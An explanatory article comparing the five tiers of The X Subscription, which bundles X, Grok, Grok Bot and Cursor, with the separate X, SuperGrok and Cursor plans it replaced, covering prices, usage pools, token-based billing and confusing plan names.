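# The X Subscription: tiers and prices compared with the plans it replaced

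## The companies, products and terms behind the bundle

The X Subscription is a single monthly plan that covers the social network X, the chatbot Grok, an AI agent called Grok Bot and the code editor Cursor. SpaceXSI, the AI company inside Elon Musk's SpaceX, launched it on 12 October 2026 with five tiers: Free at $0, Plus at $8 a month, Premium at $30, Super at $100 and Ultra at $200. Companies can also buy seats for their teams or negotiate an enterprise contract. People previously bought these products on separate plans, and existing subscribers can keep those plans at the old price. According to SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026), each comparable new tier gives more usage per dollar than the plan it replaces. To check this for their own case, buyers mostly need to know how much AI use a tier includes and which models that use covers. Someone who wants only one of the four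 products also has to decide what the other three are worth.

### The four products

X, formerly Twitter, is a social network where anyone can read and post for free. It had roughly 550 million users in March 2026, according to Chowdhry's *SpaceX*, which cites the company's filing for its stock market listing. Paying users get a checkmark on their account, tools for publishing to an audience, and fewer advertisements. The higher tiers of The X Subscription remove all advertisements from the timeline. X had sold such features on its own for years, and their price was already linked to AI. X raised the price of its most expensive plan from $22 to $40 a month just after a new version of Grok came out, according to Tech.co's *Elon Musk Hikes X Premium+ Plan Following Grok 3 Release*.

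Grok is a chatbot that answers typed or spoken questions and generates images and video, available through its own apps or a tab on X. "Grok" is also the name of the family of AI models that power the chatbot, which run inside Cursor too. Fortune (2026) counted 1.9 million subscribers to the three SuperGrok plans among the chatbot's 117 million users, or 1.6%, compared with roughly 5% of users who paid for OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2025. Subscriptions to Grok and X together brought in about $365 million in 2025, according to Chowdhry's account of the filing. That is small for a company of SpaceX's size, which partly explains why SpaceX wanted a product that programmers already paid for.

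Grok Bot is an agent, meaning software that carries out tasks on a computer instead of only answering in a chat. The user describes a job in a chat window, and Grok Bot works through it on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), signing in to the user's tools and moving between apps. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* lists sales, marketing and expenses among the jobs SpaceX gave it internally, and adds that the company did not appear to disclose which models it runs on. SpaceX released Grok Bot as a beta on 11 August 2026, and for the two months before the bundle arrived, only subscribers to the expensive SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium plans could use it.

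Cursor is a code editor, a program for writing and changing code. The San Francisco startup Anysphere launched it in 2023. At first its AI completed the next few lines as the developer typed. Now developers hand whole tasks to its agents, which write, edit, debug and review code on the developer's machine ("local" agents) or on remote servers ("cloud" agents). Its competitors include GitHub Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. According to ABI Research, Cursor stands out from them because it works with models from many makers and also has its own model family, Composer, which Anysphere trained for coding by agents. Both differences matter for the price of the bundle, because SpaceXSI includes use of its own models in a subscription and charges separately for everyone else's.

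### How one company came to own them

Musk's AI startup xAI, the maker of Grok, had merged with X by July 2025. That month, Reuters' *SpaceX invertirá US$2000 millones en la startup xAI de Musk* put the value of the combined company at $113 billion and reported that SpaceX was investing $2 billion in it. On 2 February 2026, SpaceX announced that it was acquiring xAI. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) divided the $1.25 trillion into $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI. The deal included X because the parent company, xAI Holdings, owned both the startup and the social network. The deal also brought billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026).

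SpaceX took longer to acquire Cursor. In April 2026 it said it had secured the right to either buy the company or pay it $10 billion to work together. In June, a week after its shares began trading, SpaceX chose to buy Cursor for $60 billion, as WTOP (2026) reported from a regulatory filing. It paid entirely in its own shares, according to Channel Insider's *SpaceX Completes $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor* (2026). The purchase took effect on 14 August 2026.

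By then the two companies had been building models together for months. They jointly trained Grok 4.5, which came out in July, and released Grok 4.6 two days before the purchase closed. In its statement on the closing, two months before the new prices appeared, Cursor said that access to SpaceX's chips would let it give customers "more capable models at lower cost". The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* treated this promise with some caution, noting that Cursor's earlier price rises had pushed customers towards cheaper ways of running AI coding tools. Cursor kept its name after the sale, and its legal entity is still Anysphere.

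The AI company changed its name twice in 2026, so press coverage may call it xAI, SpaceXAI or SpaceXSI. On 6 July xAI became SpaceXAI, a change that Gizmodo (2026) welcomed because nobody would have to explain the old name any more. President Trump later began urging people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and on 4 October Musk agreed, in a reply to a user on X, to rename the company SpaceXSI. He gave no date, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The change must have followed within days, because the launch announcement of 12 October uses the name SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. Some writers skip the middle name. *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X* (Smith, 2026), for example, introduces SpaceXSI as the unit formerly known as xAI.

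### The plan before the launch

Bloomberg published the first public account of a combined plan on 30 September 2026, based on an internal company document. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ summarised the report the same day in *SpaceXAI создаст общую платную подписку для чат-бота Grok и соцсети X* (2026). The document described four plans for Grok and X. The cheapest, "Lite", would cost $8 a month and give limited access to Grok, a verified badge and fewer advertisements on X. The most expensive, "Ultra", would cost $100 and was meant for power users. At the time, a subscription to Grok alone cost between $10 and $300 a month, and one to X between $3 and $40.

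A leak in early October then showed prices from $8 to $200, the range SpaceXSI launched with. The company kept the $8 entry price but calls that tier Plus. The $100 tier is now Super, and Ultra costs $200, twice its price in the September document. Every tier includes Cursor, which ПРАЙМ's account of the September plan did not mention. An article that lists Ultra at $100 is describing the draft, so its figures are no use for a comparison with the tiers on sale. Reports published after the launch are more reliable on this point. *X Launches Unified Subscription Bundling Grok, Cursor and Premium* (Kanchwala, 2026), for instance, lists five tiers, with paid plans from $8.

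### How AI use is measured and charged

An AI model reads and writes text in tokens, fragments that are often a little shorter than an English word. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token because a task that takes more tokens needs more computing. A question in a chat may take a few hundred tokens, while a coding agent can take hundreds of thousands because the model processes text at every step as the agent reads files, makes a change, runs the program, reads the result and tries again.

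The API list price is the published price per million tokens that a developer pays to call a model from their own program. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. Developers normally pay a lower price for input, the text sent to the model, and a higher price for output, the text it generates. In July 2026, Quartz (2026) listed Grok 4.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 cost $5 and $25.

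Suppose an agent reads 400,000 tokens and writes 50,000 during a job. On Grok 4.5, the input costs 0.4 × $2 = $0.80 and the output costs 0.05 × $6 = $0.30, for a total of $1.10. On Claude Opus 4.8, the same token counts cost $2.00 + $1.25 = $3.25, about three times as much. On real jobs the token counts will differ between models, since one may need fewer tokens to finish the same work or may get it right at the first attempt. List prices are based on the number of tokens processed, regardless of the quality of the result.

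Subscribers do not normally see these sums, because a subscription includes a usage pool, an allowance of AI use that the company refills at set intervals. In The X Subscription, using Grok models in the Grok apps, the Grok tab on X or Cursor draws on the same pool, so a subscriber who uses the chatbot heavily has less left for coding. According to SpaceXSI's announcement, the pool is 4 times the size of the Plus tier's for Premium, 15 times for Super and 50 times for Ultra. Buyers can use these ratios to compare the tiers, but the announcement does not give the size of any pool in tokens, so they cannot tell from it alone how long a pool will last.

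Only Cursor models, the company's own Grok and Composer families offered in Cursor, draw on the pool. Subscribers on the Premium tier and above can also use third-party models there, meaning those from other companies, such as Anthropic's Claude. SpaceXSI charges for these separately at API list prices, and the subscriber pays from prepaid credit added through top-ups. In the example above, a subscriber on the $30 tier who gave the job to Grok 4.5 would use some of the pool and pay nothing more. Giving it to Claude Opus 4.8 would leave the pool unchanged and take $3.25 from the prepaid credit, so ten such jobs would cost more than the month's subscription. For a programmer who prefers another company's models, this rule may matter more than the size of the pool.

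Teams pay monthly for each seat, which is one person's place on a team plan. SpaceXSI charges the same for a seat as for the individual tier of the same name, so an employer pays $300 a month for ten Premium seats.

### Plans that share a name

SpaceXSI reused several names from the plans it was replacing. "Premium" is now a $30 tier covering all the products, but X Premium was an $8 plan for the social network, and still is for existing subscribers. The announcement's opening lines present X Premium as one of the four things in the bundle, but its price table lists Premium as a tier that includes the benefits of X Premium+, a different old plan. The old and new "Ultra" plans are even easier to confuse because they cost the same.

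| Name used from here on | What it is | Price per month |
|---|---|---|
| the Premium tier | new plan for all four products | $30 |
| X Premium | old plan for the social network | $8 |
| X Premium+ | old plan for the social network | $40 |
| the Ultra tier | new plan for all four products | $200 |
| Cursor Ultra | old plan for Cursor alone | $200 |

Two other pairs of names are easy to confuse. The Super tier is the new $100 plan, while SuperGrok is an old plan for the chatbot, with a cheaper version called SuperGrok Lite and a more expensive one called SuperGrok Heavy. The Plus tier is the new $8 plan and is unrelated to X Premium+, which people often read aloud as "Premium Plus". From here on, "tier" always refers to The X Subscription. An "old plan" is any SuperGrok, X Premium or Cursor plan sold before 12 October 2026, including one a subscriber has chosen to keep. Cursor calls its own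 old plans "legacy plans".

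## The separate plans sold before October 2026

Before 12 October 2026, someone who wanted all four products had to buy from three price lists. X sold three paid plans for the social network, the AI company sold four for Grok, and Cursor sold three for its editor, plus a cheaper one in India. Grok Bot had no plan of its own and came with some of the others. The lists overlapped, and a buyer could easily miss this and pay twice for the same thing. By April 2026 the most expensive X plan came with SuperGrok, and in August the most expensive Grok plan came with Cursor Ultra.

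| Product | Old plan | Price per month | Price per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Basic | $3 | $32 |
| X | X Premium | $8 | $84 |
| X | X Premium+ | $40 | $395 |
| Grok | SuperGrok Lite | $10 | probably $100 |
| Grok | SuperGrok | $30 | $300 |
| Grok | SuperGrok Plus | $100 | not known |
| Grok | SuperGrok Heavy | $300 | $3,000 |
| Cursor | Hobby | $0 | $0 |
| Cursor | Start (India only) | ₹649 | not known |
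| Cursor | Pro | $20 | $192 |
| Cursor | Pro+ | $60 | $576 |
| Cursor | Cursor Ultra | $200 | $1,920 |

The monthly prices are well supported. X publishes its own, *Pricing and plans* lists Cursor's, and the ranges in Bloomberg's September report match the table. X's prices are for plans bought on its website, and the same plans cost more in the iPhone and Android apps because of app store fees.

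Some of the annual prices are less certain. The software developer Simon Willison noted the ones for SuperGrok and SuperGrok Heavy in July 2025. Apple's App Store listed SuperGrok Lite at $10 and $100 without billing periods. The $100 is probably for a year, since a year of SuperGrok also cost ten times the monthly price. Cursor's annual prices come from the comparison site Subchoice, which lists Cursor Ultra at $160 a month and Pro+ at $48 when billed annually, a 20% discount. It lists Pro at $1.33 a month, which can't be right. The site appears to have mistakenly divided a monthly rate of $16, also a 20% discount, by 12.

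### The plans for X

X launched Basic in October 2023 with features that included longer posts, editing and video downloads (Fortune, 2023). Subscribers can edit a post for one hour after publishing it, but they cannot edit replies. Basic subscribers got no checkmark and no share of X's revenue, and they saw as many ads as people who paid nothing.

X Premium, at $8, added the blue checkmark, which once meant that someone had verified the account as notable and authentic. It now means that the account pays for X Premium or X Premium+ and meets a few conditions, such as having a profile photo and a confirmed phone number. X Premium also cut advertisements by about half in the two main timelines, For You and Following, but not in replies or on profiles. Subscribers were also eligible to earn money from their posts.

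X Premium+ removed nearly all advertisements, including those in replies and on profiles, although X warned that subscribers might still see some sponsored content. X also ranked Premium+ subscribers' replies higher than anyone else's. Only this plan included Articles, for publishing long texts, and Radar, for searching posts.

X launched Premium+ at $16 a month in October 2023, while major brands were pulling their advertising from the site. The price rose to $22 in December 2024, according to Neowin. X made the Grok 2 model free for all its users that same month, according to Metronome's *xAI*. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, and X raised the price of Premium+ again, from $22 to $40 a month and from $229 to $395 a year. The monthly price also rose from £17 to £31 in Britain and from €21 to €38 in most of Europe. Basic and X Premium stayed at $3 and $8 a month throughout.

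X Premium+ cost two and a half times as much after 16 months, and much of what subscribers got for the higher price was AI. At the time of the second rise, Tech.co reported that free users could send Grok 10 prompts and generate 10 images every two hours, and have it analyse three images a day. The limits for X Premium+ subscribers were 100 prompts, 100 images and 25 analyses. Anyone who wanted X without advertisements had to pay for this extra AI use too, even if they didn't use Grok.

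### Whether X Premium+ included SuperGrok

In February 2025, X Premium+ gave access to Grok 3, but Neowin reported that the model's reasoning features, its DeepSearch research tool and unlimited image generation would require a separate SuperGrok subscription.

By April 2026 X had changed this. Mark (2026) checked X's own signup page while logged in on 7 April and described it in *How to choose between X Premium, SuperGrok, and Heavy*. The page listed SuperGrok, valued at $30 a month, as part of X Premium+, while X Premium came only with "Enhanced Grok access". Mark's blog promotes shared SuperGrok accounts, so it is not a neutral guide to which plan to buy, but other sources also report that X Premium+ included SuperGrok. One is Kira's *xAI pricing explained*, a guide from the software company eesel, which listed it as included in June.

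The companies' help pages are consistent with this, though less explicit. X's help pages described the benefit only as higher limits on Grok. xAI's *FAQ*, last updated on 6 July 2026, says that users can connect their X and Grok accounts so that xAI can see their X subscription and grant its benefits. Cursor later put SuperGrok and X Premium+ on the same level when setting how much Grok Bot usage each should give. Together, this evidence makes it very likely that X Premium+ included SuperGrok from April 2026 at the latest.

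For anyone who would have bought SuperGrok anyway, the X features in X Premium+ therefore cost only $10 a month more. Someone who paid for both plans was spending $30 a month on a Grok plan they already had. The $90 that SpaceXSI gives as the combined price of the old plans includes this duplicate $30, because it counts SuperGrok and X Premium+ separately.

### The SuperGrok plans

Free Grok users could chat, search the web, generate images and video, talk to the chatbot and upload files. SuperGrok raised the limits on all of these and gave subscribers priority at busy times. According to Kira, the biggest difference was a multi-agent mode, in which several copies of the AI work on parts of a question at the same time and combine their results into one answer. Subscribers also got an early version of Grok Build, a programming tool.

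xAI added SuperGrok Heavy in July 2025, when it released Grok 4. The plan cost ten times as much as SuperGrok. It gave access to Grok 4 Heavy, a version of the model that spends longer on hard problems, and to much higher limits. Mark found no published figures for how much higher they were, and no fixed daily caps for the other Grok plans either.

The two remaining plans came in 2026 and filled gaps in the price list. Elon Musk revealed SuperGrok Lite in March by posting a screenshot of it. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), the $10 plan allowed a handful of images and videos a day, with videos limited to six seconds at a low 480p resolution. Conversations could run twice as long as on the free version, and subscribers got one AI agent.

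SuperGrok Plus, at $100 a month, also appeared quietly, around the beginning of August. Enterprise DNA's *xAI added a $100/month "SuperGrok Plus" tier* relied on an account on X that tracks AI news and warned that the plan might be only a test. The article described higher usage limits and a feature for building and publishing an app with one tap. The company's documentation listed the plan later that month, confirming that it was real. The plan was on sale for little more than two months before The X Subscription replaced it.

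Shortly before the launch, xAI also changed how it measured usage. Until June 2026, each Grok product had its own daily limit, so a subscriber could run out of image generation with most of their chat allowance unused. xAI then began moving paying users to a single weekly pool that they could use for any Grok product. A high-quality video takes far more from the pool than a chat message. Subscribers could see what percentage of the week's allowance they had used, but not how many tokens it contained.

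Subscribers who used up their weekly pool lost access to paid features until it reset, but they could still chat and use voice within the free limits. They could also buy extra credits, starting at $5, which expired after a year. xAI warned that these credits cost more per action than the usage included in a plan, and advised people who regularly ran out to upgrade instead. The X Subscription kept the weekly pool and extended it to Cursor.

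### Grok Bot and the free Cursor Ultra offer

At first, Grok Bot came only with SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium. Ten days later, on 21 August, the company extended it to SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and Cursor Teams Standard, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the company's documentation. This lowered the price of the cheapest individual plan with Grok Bot from $200 to $60 a month.

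Cheaper plans have since joined the list. Cursor's *Link SuperGrok for Grok Bot*, a help page from after the October launch, gives three levels of Grok Bot usage for people on old plans:

| Grok Bot usage | Cursor plan | Grok or X plan |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Pro | SuperGrok or X Premium+ |
| Middle | Pro+ | SuperGrok Plus |
| Highest | Cursor Ultra | SuperGrok Heavy |

SuperGrok Lite does not give access to Grok Bot. To use Grok Bot through a Grok or X plan, the subscriber must link that account to a Cursor account. If the subscriber has two plans, Grok Bot uses whichever gives more rather than combining them. Linking SuperGrok Plus moves a Cursor Pro subscriber up to the middle level but gives a Pro+ subscriber nothing extra.

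In August, linking had offered SuperGrok Heavy subscribers far more. According to Cursor's *Get access with SuperGrok Heavy*, they received the whole Cursor Ultra plan at no charge and did not need to give Cursor a payment card. They paid $300 a month for two plans that cost $500 separately. The offer was open to individuals but not team accounts, and people who already paid for Cursor Ultra got nothing extra.

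Cursor first offered Heavy subscribers one free month of Cursor Ultra, then extended the offer for as long as their Heavy subscription stayed active, but did not update its help page. A staff member confirmed the longer period in *Free Cursor Ultra with Grok*, a thread on Cursor's forum. Several customers in the thread could not get the benefit. Some had deleted the Cursor account they first linked, but their Grok account was still tied to it. Another said that Cursor Ultra had worked for about half a day before the account went back to the free plan. Staff called the linking error a known problem and could not say when they would fix it.

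Cursor withdrew the free plan between late August and late October 2026. Its newer help page describes linking as "a usage grant, not a Cursor plan". A Heavy subscriber who links an account today gets the highest level of Grok Bot usage but must pay separately for Cursor Ultra. An article from August that counts Cursor Ultra as part of SuperGrok Heavy is therefore out of date. It is unclear whether people who already claimed the free plan could keep it. Linking is also permanent. Staff told forum users in the summer that the accounts team could remove a link, but according to the newer page even support cannot.

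### Cursor's move from requests to dollars

Cursor's free Hobby plan gave limited access to its agents, chat and automatic code completion. The three main paid plans, Pro, Pro+ and Cursor Ultra, differed mostly in how much AI use they included. In 2025, Cursor had completely changed how it counted that use.

Until June 2025, a Pro subscriber could send 500 requests a month to models from other companies. A request to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet counted as two. A one-line question used as much of the allowance as a long job in which the model read much of a program. Newer models could work longer on a single request, so the gap in cost between simple and hard requests kept growing. Cursor said the hardest requests cost it about ten times as much as simple ones.

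Suppose a request made Claude Sonnet 4 read 100,000 tokens and write 5,000. At the model's 2025 list price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the request would cost $0.30 + $0.075 = $0.375. Cursor's old Pro plan covered 250 such requests, worth about $94, for $20 a month, so Cursor could lose a lot of money on customers who worked this way.

On 16 June 2025 Cursor replaced the request limit with $20 of model use at API list prices. The same subscriber could now send about 53 of these requests before paying extra. Cursor also launched the $200 Ultra plan that day, with 20 times the usage of Pro. Berkowitz described the new Pro plan at launch as unlimited within certain rate limits, and reported that subscribers could keep the old system through an advanced setting.

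Many customers did not realise that they could now work past the limit and be charged for it. Under the old system they had expected Cursor to cut them off. Some ran up large bills, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *Cursor*. In early July Cursor apologised, published an explanation and offered refunds for unexpected charges between 16 June and 4 July. Willison took the episode as a sign that investors' money might soon stop subsidising the use of AI models. A company with as many users as Cursor no longer needed to sell tokens at a loss to attract customers.

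### Two monthly pools

By the summer of 2026 Cursor had split the usage included in its plans into two pools, one for Cursor models and one for third-party models, with the latter charged at their makers' API rates. All three main paid plans had both pools, while the Indian Start plan had only the Cursor-model pool. Both pools reset each month and, as Cursor's *Usage and limits* explains, unused usage did not roll over. A subscriber who emptied a pool could turn on "on-demand usage" and pay for further requests at the same rates. Subscribers who kept an old plan still have this system.

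The choice of model determines which pool a request uses. Cursor's Auto setting picks a model for the user. On individual plans, an Auto request counts as use of a Cursor model, even if a third-party model handles it. However, an agent can start helper agents that run a specific third-party model, and their work counts against the third-party pool even when the user has selected Auto.

Cursor's staff gave the size of the third-party pool in the 2026 forum thread *How much usage is available on the $200 subscription?* The last column below is based on the previous section's coding job, which costs $3.25 on Claude Opus 4.8.

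| Old Cursor plan | Price per month | Third-party use included | Included use per dollar paid | Example jobs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | $20 | $1.00 | 6 |
| Pro+ | $60 | $70 | $1.17 | 21 |
| Cursor Ultra | $200 | $400 | $2.00 | 123 |

Cursor Ultra was by far the best value for people who used a lot of third-party models. It cost ten times as much as Pro and included 20 times as much usage. That is $400, based on Pro's $20, but the customer who started the thread miscalculated it as $4,000. The new Ultra tier's figure of 50 times is relative to the Plus tier, not Pro.

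The three amounts are the latest available, but Cursor no longer guarantees even the smallest in its documentation. It used to say that individual plans included "at least $20" of third-party use. Cursor removed that wording on 24 August 2026, as Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) recorded, and its table of plans now marked third-party models only as included on Pro and above. This does not show that Cursor reduced the allowance, but people on an old plan should check their balance under Spending in Cursor's dashboard.

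Cursor has never published the size of the pool for its own models. In another forum thread, *Question about First-party models pool limits*, staff confirmed that the pool grows with each more expensive plan but would not give an exact ratio, saying only that Cursor Ultra offered about 20 times as much as Pro in total. Customers have tried to estimate the pool's size from their dashboards. One, apparently on Cursor Ultra, reported having used $759, or 77% of it. That would make the whole pool worth about $990 a month, more than twice the third-party allowance. This estimate relies on one customer's report, and Cursor could change the pool at any time.

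In July 2026, Cursor doubled the pool for its own models. It announced the change in the editor as "2x Included Usage", and some subscribers thought their whole allowance had doubled. Staff explained in *Now Available 2x Included Usage* that the third-party pool stayed the same. They also had to explain that the increase was separate from a half-price offer on Grok 4.5, which ended on 21 July, while the larger pool had no end date. The increase applied to Pro, Pro+, Cursor Ultra and the team plans, but not to Enterprise customers or subscribers still on the old system of counting requests.

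## What each of the five tiers costs and includes

The X Subscription puts all four products on one price list. The day after the launch, Kanchwala noted that SpaceXSI had not said whether it would keep selling Cursor separately. Cursor has since stated on its help pages that its old plans are closed to new customers, so a new customer who wants only the code editor has to pick one of the five tiers.

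The table below combines the tier descriptions in SpaceXSI's *Pricing* and Cursor's *Models & Pricing*. Most feature differences are between Plus and Premium. Above Premium, subscribers mainly pay for more AI use.

| | Free | Plus | Premium | Super | Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per month | $0 | $8 | $30 | $100 | $200 |
| Price per year | $0 | $80 | $300 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Saved by paying yearly | – | $16 | $60 | $200 | $400 |
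| Included AI usage | Limited | Base | 4× Plus | 15× Plus | 50× Plus |
| Checkmark and creator tools on X | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ads in the X timeline | Yes | Fewer | None | None | None |
| Cursor models | Limited use | Fixed settings | Adjustable settings | Adjustable settings | Adjustable settings |
| Third-party models in Cursor | No | No | Paid separately | Paid separately | Paid separately |
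| Auto, cloud agents, automations, Bugbot, Origin | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grok Bot | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Video generation | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | 1080p, 15 seconds | 1080p, 15 seconds |
| Priority at peak times | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Earliest access to new products and models | No | No | No | No | Yes |

### Annual billing, tax and local prices

A year costs ten times the monthly price on every paid tier, so annual billing saves two months' payments, or 16.7%, a little less than the 20% discount on Cursor's old plans. Annual billing saves money only for people who stay longer than ten months. Someone who pays for Premium by the month and cancels after six months spends $180, compared with $300 for the year.

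Buyers who are unsure how much they will use have another reason to start with monthly billing. According to Cursor, an upgrade takes effect right away, but a downgrade takes effect only at the end of the billing period. Someone who pays $2,000 for a year of Ultra would presumably have to wait until the year ends to move to a smaller plan. To avoid paying for another period, subscribers must cancel at least 24 hours before the renewal date.

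These prices exclude tax. VAT at 20%, for example, would raise $30 a month to $36. Both companies list the tiers in US dollars, and prices in other currencies may not be exact conversions. Kanchwala puts Plus at about ₹800 a month in India, but this appears to be the $8 price converted into rupees. Cursor's old Start plan cost Indian buyers ₹649 with tax included. Cursor lists Plus as the comparable new tier, which costs more but adds the paid features of X and a larger share of Grok.

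The price may also depend on where people subscribe, since X's old plans cost more in its phone apps than on the web. The price lists for the new tiers don't include separate app prices, so anyone subscribing on a phone may want to check the website's price first. Cheap offers from other sellers are risky because SpaceXSI authorises no resellers and warns that it may suspend or terminate accounts bought from them.

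### Free

The Free tier includes posting, replying and following on X, and a limited number of requests to Grok and to Cursor's agents. In Cursor, it works the same way as the old Hobby plan and runs on Cursor models.

The official pages differ on whether Free includes a usage pool. SpaceXSI says in its pricing page FAQ that every tier includes one, but its description of the Free tier lists "limited" requests and doesn't mention a shared pool. Cursor mentions a pool only for paid plans, which fits better with the rest of the documentation. Free users should expect to reach their limits quickly.

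Free users may also be able to try Grok Bot, although their tier does not include it. Cursor's *Plans and billing* describes a trial usage credit that lasts up to seven days. The credit shrinks with the number of steps and tokens an agent uses, so one large job can use it all up. The trial never turns into a paid plan, but Apple's separate introductory offer in the iPhone app becomes a paid subscription unless the user cancels.

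### Plus at $8

On X, Plus adds the checkmark, creator tools, advanced analytics and fewer advertisements in the timeline. The old X Premium plan cost the same and had similar benefits. In *X launches unified subscription packages*, Hutchinson (2026) wrote that the new packages would include all current X Premium features and differ in their access to AI. That is too broad, because the Free tier has only the standard version of X, and the new Premium tier has better X features than Plus.

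SpaceXSI is unclear about how many ads a Plus subscriber will see. It lists ad-free scrolling on "some surfaces" in its feature comparison, but promises only fewer ads in the timeline in its summary of the tier. If Plus works like the old X Premium plan, which seems likely given the price and the summary, subscribers will still see about half the usual ads in their timelines.

Plus also includes Grok's chat and voice features, the image generator Imagine and the programming tool Grok Build. Another item on the list, "Grok API access", lets subscribers call Grok models from their own programs, but the $8 price does not cover these calls. SpaceXSI charges for each one at its standard rates and does not count it against the pool.

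SpaceXSI's summary of Plus lists "Cursor" without any qualification. The restrictions are in Cursor's own documentation, and they are extensive. Plus subscribers can use the agent with four models: Grok 4.7, Grok 4.6, Grok 4.5 and Composer 2.5. They cannot change how these models run:

- Fast mode, which returns answers sooner at a higher price per token, is off.
- Effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, stays at medium.
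- Grok 4.7 has a context window of 256,000 tokens, meaning the amount of text it can take into account at once. The model can handle up to 500,000.

SpaceXSI and Cursor don't explain these limits, but cost is a likely reason, since the fixed settings keep $8 subscribers from running the models in the most expensive ways. For use beyond the pool, Cursor charges $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Grok 4.7 at standard settings. Fast mode doubles both prices, as does a context longer than 256,000 tokens, and combining the two triples the standard prices. For Composer 2.5, Fast mode costs six times the standard rate.

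Plus also leaves out Auto, cloud agents, automations, code hosting and AI code review. Subscribers cannot use third-party models, either by paying extra or by entering their own API key, which would let them pay another model maker directly. Someone who writes code occasionally and is happy with Grok or Composer may not miss any of this, but Plus is unsuitable for a programmer who relies on Claude or GPT, even for light use.

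Cursor had already set these limits on its Indian Start plan, which had the same four models, medium effort and standard speed, and also lacked Auto and third-party models. Cursor tells Start subscribers who want to change the effort level or turn on Fast mode to move to Premium or higher, or to one of its more expensive old plans.

### Premium at $30

For another $22 a month, Premium removes most of the restrictions on Cursor. Subscribers can choose the effort level and Fast mode, and they get five further tools:

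- Auto picks a model for each request.
- Cloud agents work on code on remote servers instead of the developer's own machine.
- Automations start agents without a new prompt, for example on a schedule or after a change to the code.
- Bugbot reviews code changes and points out possible errors.
- Origin stores a project's code online, as GitHub does.

Auto has three modes, but individual subscribers get only Cost mode. As on the old plans, Cursor counts these requests as use of its own models, so a Premium subscriber may get an answer from a third-party model at no extra charge. The subscriber can't choose which model, and selecting one by name still costs extra.

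Premium is also the cheapest tier with Grok Bot. Cursor states that Premium, Super and Ultra include it and that Free and Plus do not. Readers could conclude otherwise from SpaceXSI's pricing page, because its answer about the usage pool refers to every tier and lists Grok Bot among the products covered. On the new tiers, Grok Bot needs no linked accounts and draws on the same weekly pool as the chatbot and the code editor.

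The other confusing item is "Latest Grok models", which SpaceXSI lists among the features Premium adds to Plus. Kanchwala also described newer Grok models as a benefit of the higher tiers. This is wrong for Cursor, where Plus subscribers can already use Grok 4.7, the newest Grok model on Cursor's list. Upgrading gives them control over its settings but no newer version. SpaceXSI may be referring to the models in the Grok apps, where access could be different. Cursor's documentation is the better guide for programmers because it names the models and settings for each tier.

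On X, Premium subscribers get a higher ranking for their replies, a "preferred @handle" and far fewer ads. SpaceXSI's launch announcement says higher tiers remove ads from the timeline "entirely", while its pricing page lists ad-free scrolling on "most surfaces". These can both be true, because the timeline is only one part of X. X's help pages say X Premium+ subscribers see no ads in their timelines but still see some in replies, in the Explore section and in a few other places. SpaceXSI says Premium includes the benefits of X Premium+, so new subscribers should see ads only in those same places.

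Plus and Premium subscribers also get a small financial benefit if they use X Money, X's payment service. SpaceXSI lists a 6% annual yield for both tiers, but Plus subscribers must use direct deposit to get it, which usually means having their pay sent to the account. Cashback is 3% on both tiers.

### Which tiers can generate video

Premium is the cheapest tier whose description mentions making videos. Super adds 15-second videos at 1080p. The old SuperGrok Lite plan offered six-second videos at 480p. SpaceXSI's tier descriptions give no resolution or length for Premium's videos, so buyers can't tell from them how much better Super's are.

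It is less clear what image and video generation Plus subscribers get. Their tier includes Imagine, but SpaceXSI first mentions "AI images & videos" under Premium. Taken literally, that would mean images also start at Premium, which can't be right if Plus has Imagine. The line may mean that Premium offers more or better generation, or that only video starts there. The first reading is plausible because even free Grok users could generate some video before the launch. Anyone subscribing mainly to make videos may want to check the video row in the pricing page's full comparison before choosing Plus.

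### Super at $100 and Ultra at $200

The pricing page lists a few extras for the tiers above Premium, although the table in SpaceXSI's announcement describes both Super and Ultra as including "all of the above features", which suggests that they differ from Premium only in usage. Besides the better videos, Super subscribers get priority when the service is busy. This could matter to someone who works with agents all day, but SpaceXSI does not state how long people on cheaper tiers have to wait.

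The company's speed claims are just as hard to compare, because it promises "faster Chat responses" on Premium and "lightning-fast replies" on Super without giving times for either. They are a weak reason to pay $70 more a month. A subscriber who finds Premium slow can upgrade immediately and see whether Super is faster.

Ultra includes everything in Super and a much larger usage pool. SpaceXSI lists no other additions in its summary of the tier. Cursor also lists the earliest access to new products and models, but does not specify how much earlier. No coding tool, X feature or type of video is exclusive to Ultra, so for most people the choice between the two tiers depends on how often they would run out of usage on Super.

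### Who SpaceXSI recommends each tier for

SpaceXSI recommends Plus for "social creators with limited AI usage", Premium for people new to AI, Super for people who use agents every day, and Ultra for power users. Cursor gives similar advice and describes Ultra's power users as people who run several agents or automations, though automations are already available on Premium.

This advice works reasonably well for people who use Grok and Cursor models, but it doesn't cover people who mainly want an X timeline without ads. They need Premium, even if they have no interest in AI, because Plus only reduces the ads.

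SpaceXSI's advice for daily agent users, which points to Super, could also mislead programmers who prefer third-party models. Premium, Super and Ultra include no third-party usage. Twenty Claude Opus 4.8 jobs a month like the earlier example, at $3.25 each, would add $65 to the price of any of these tiers, for a monthly total of $95 with Premium, $165 with Super and $265 with Ultra. Premium is the sensible choice unless the programmer also uses a lot of Grok or Composer.

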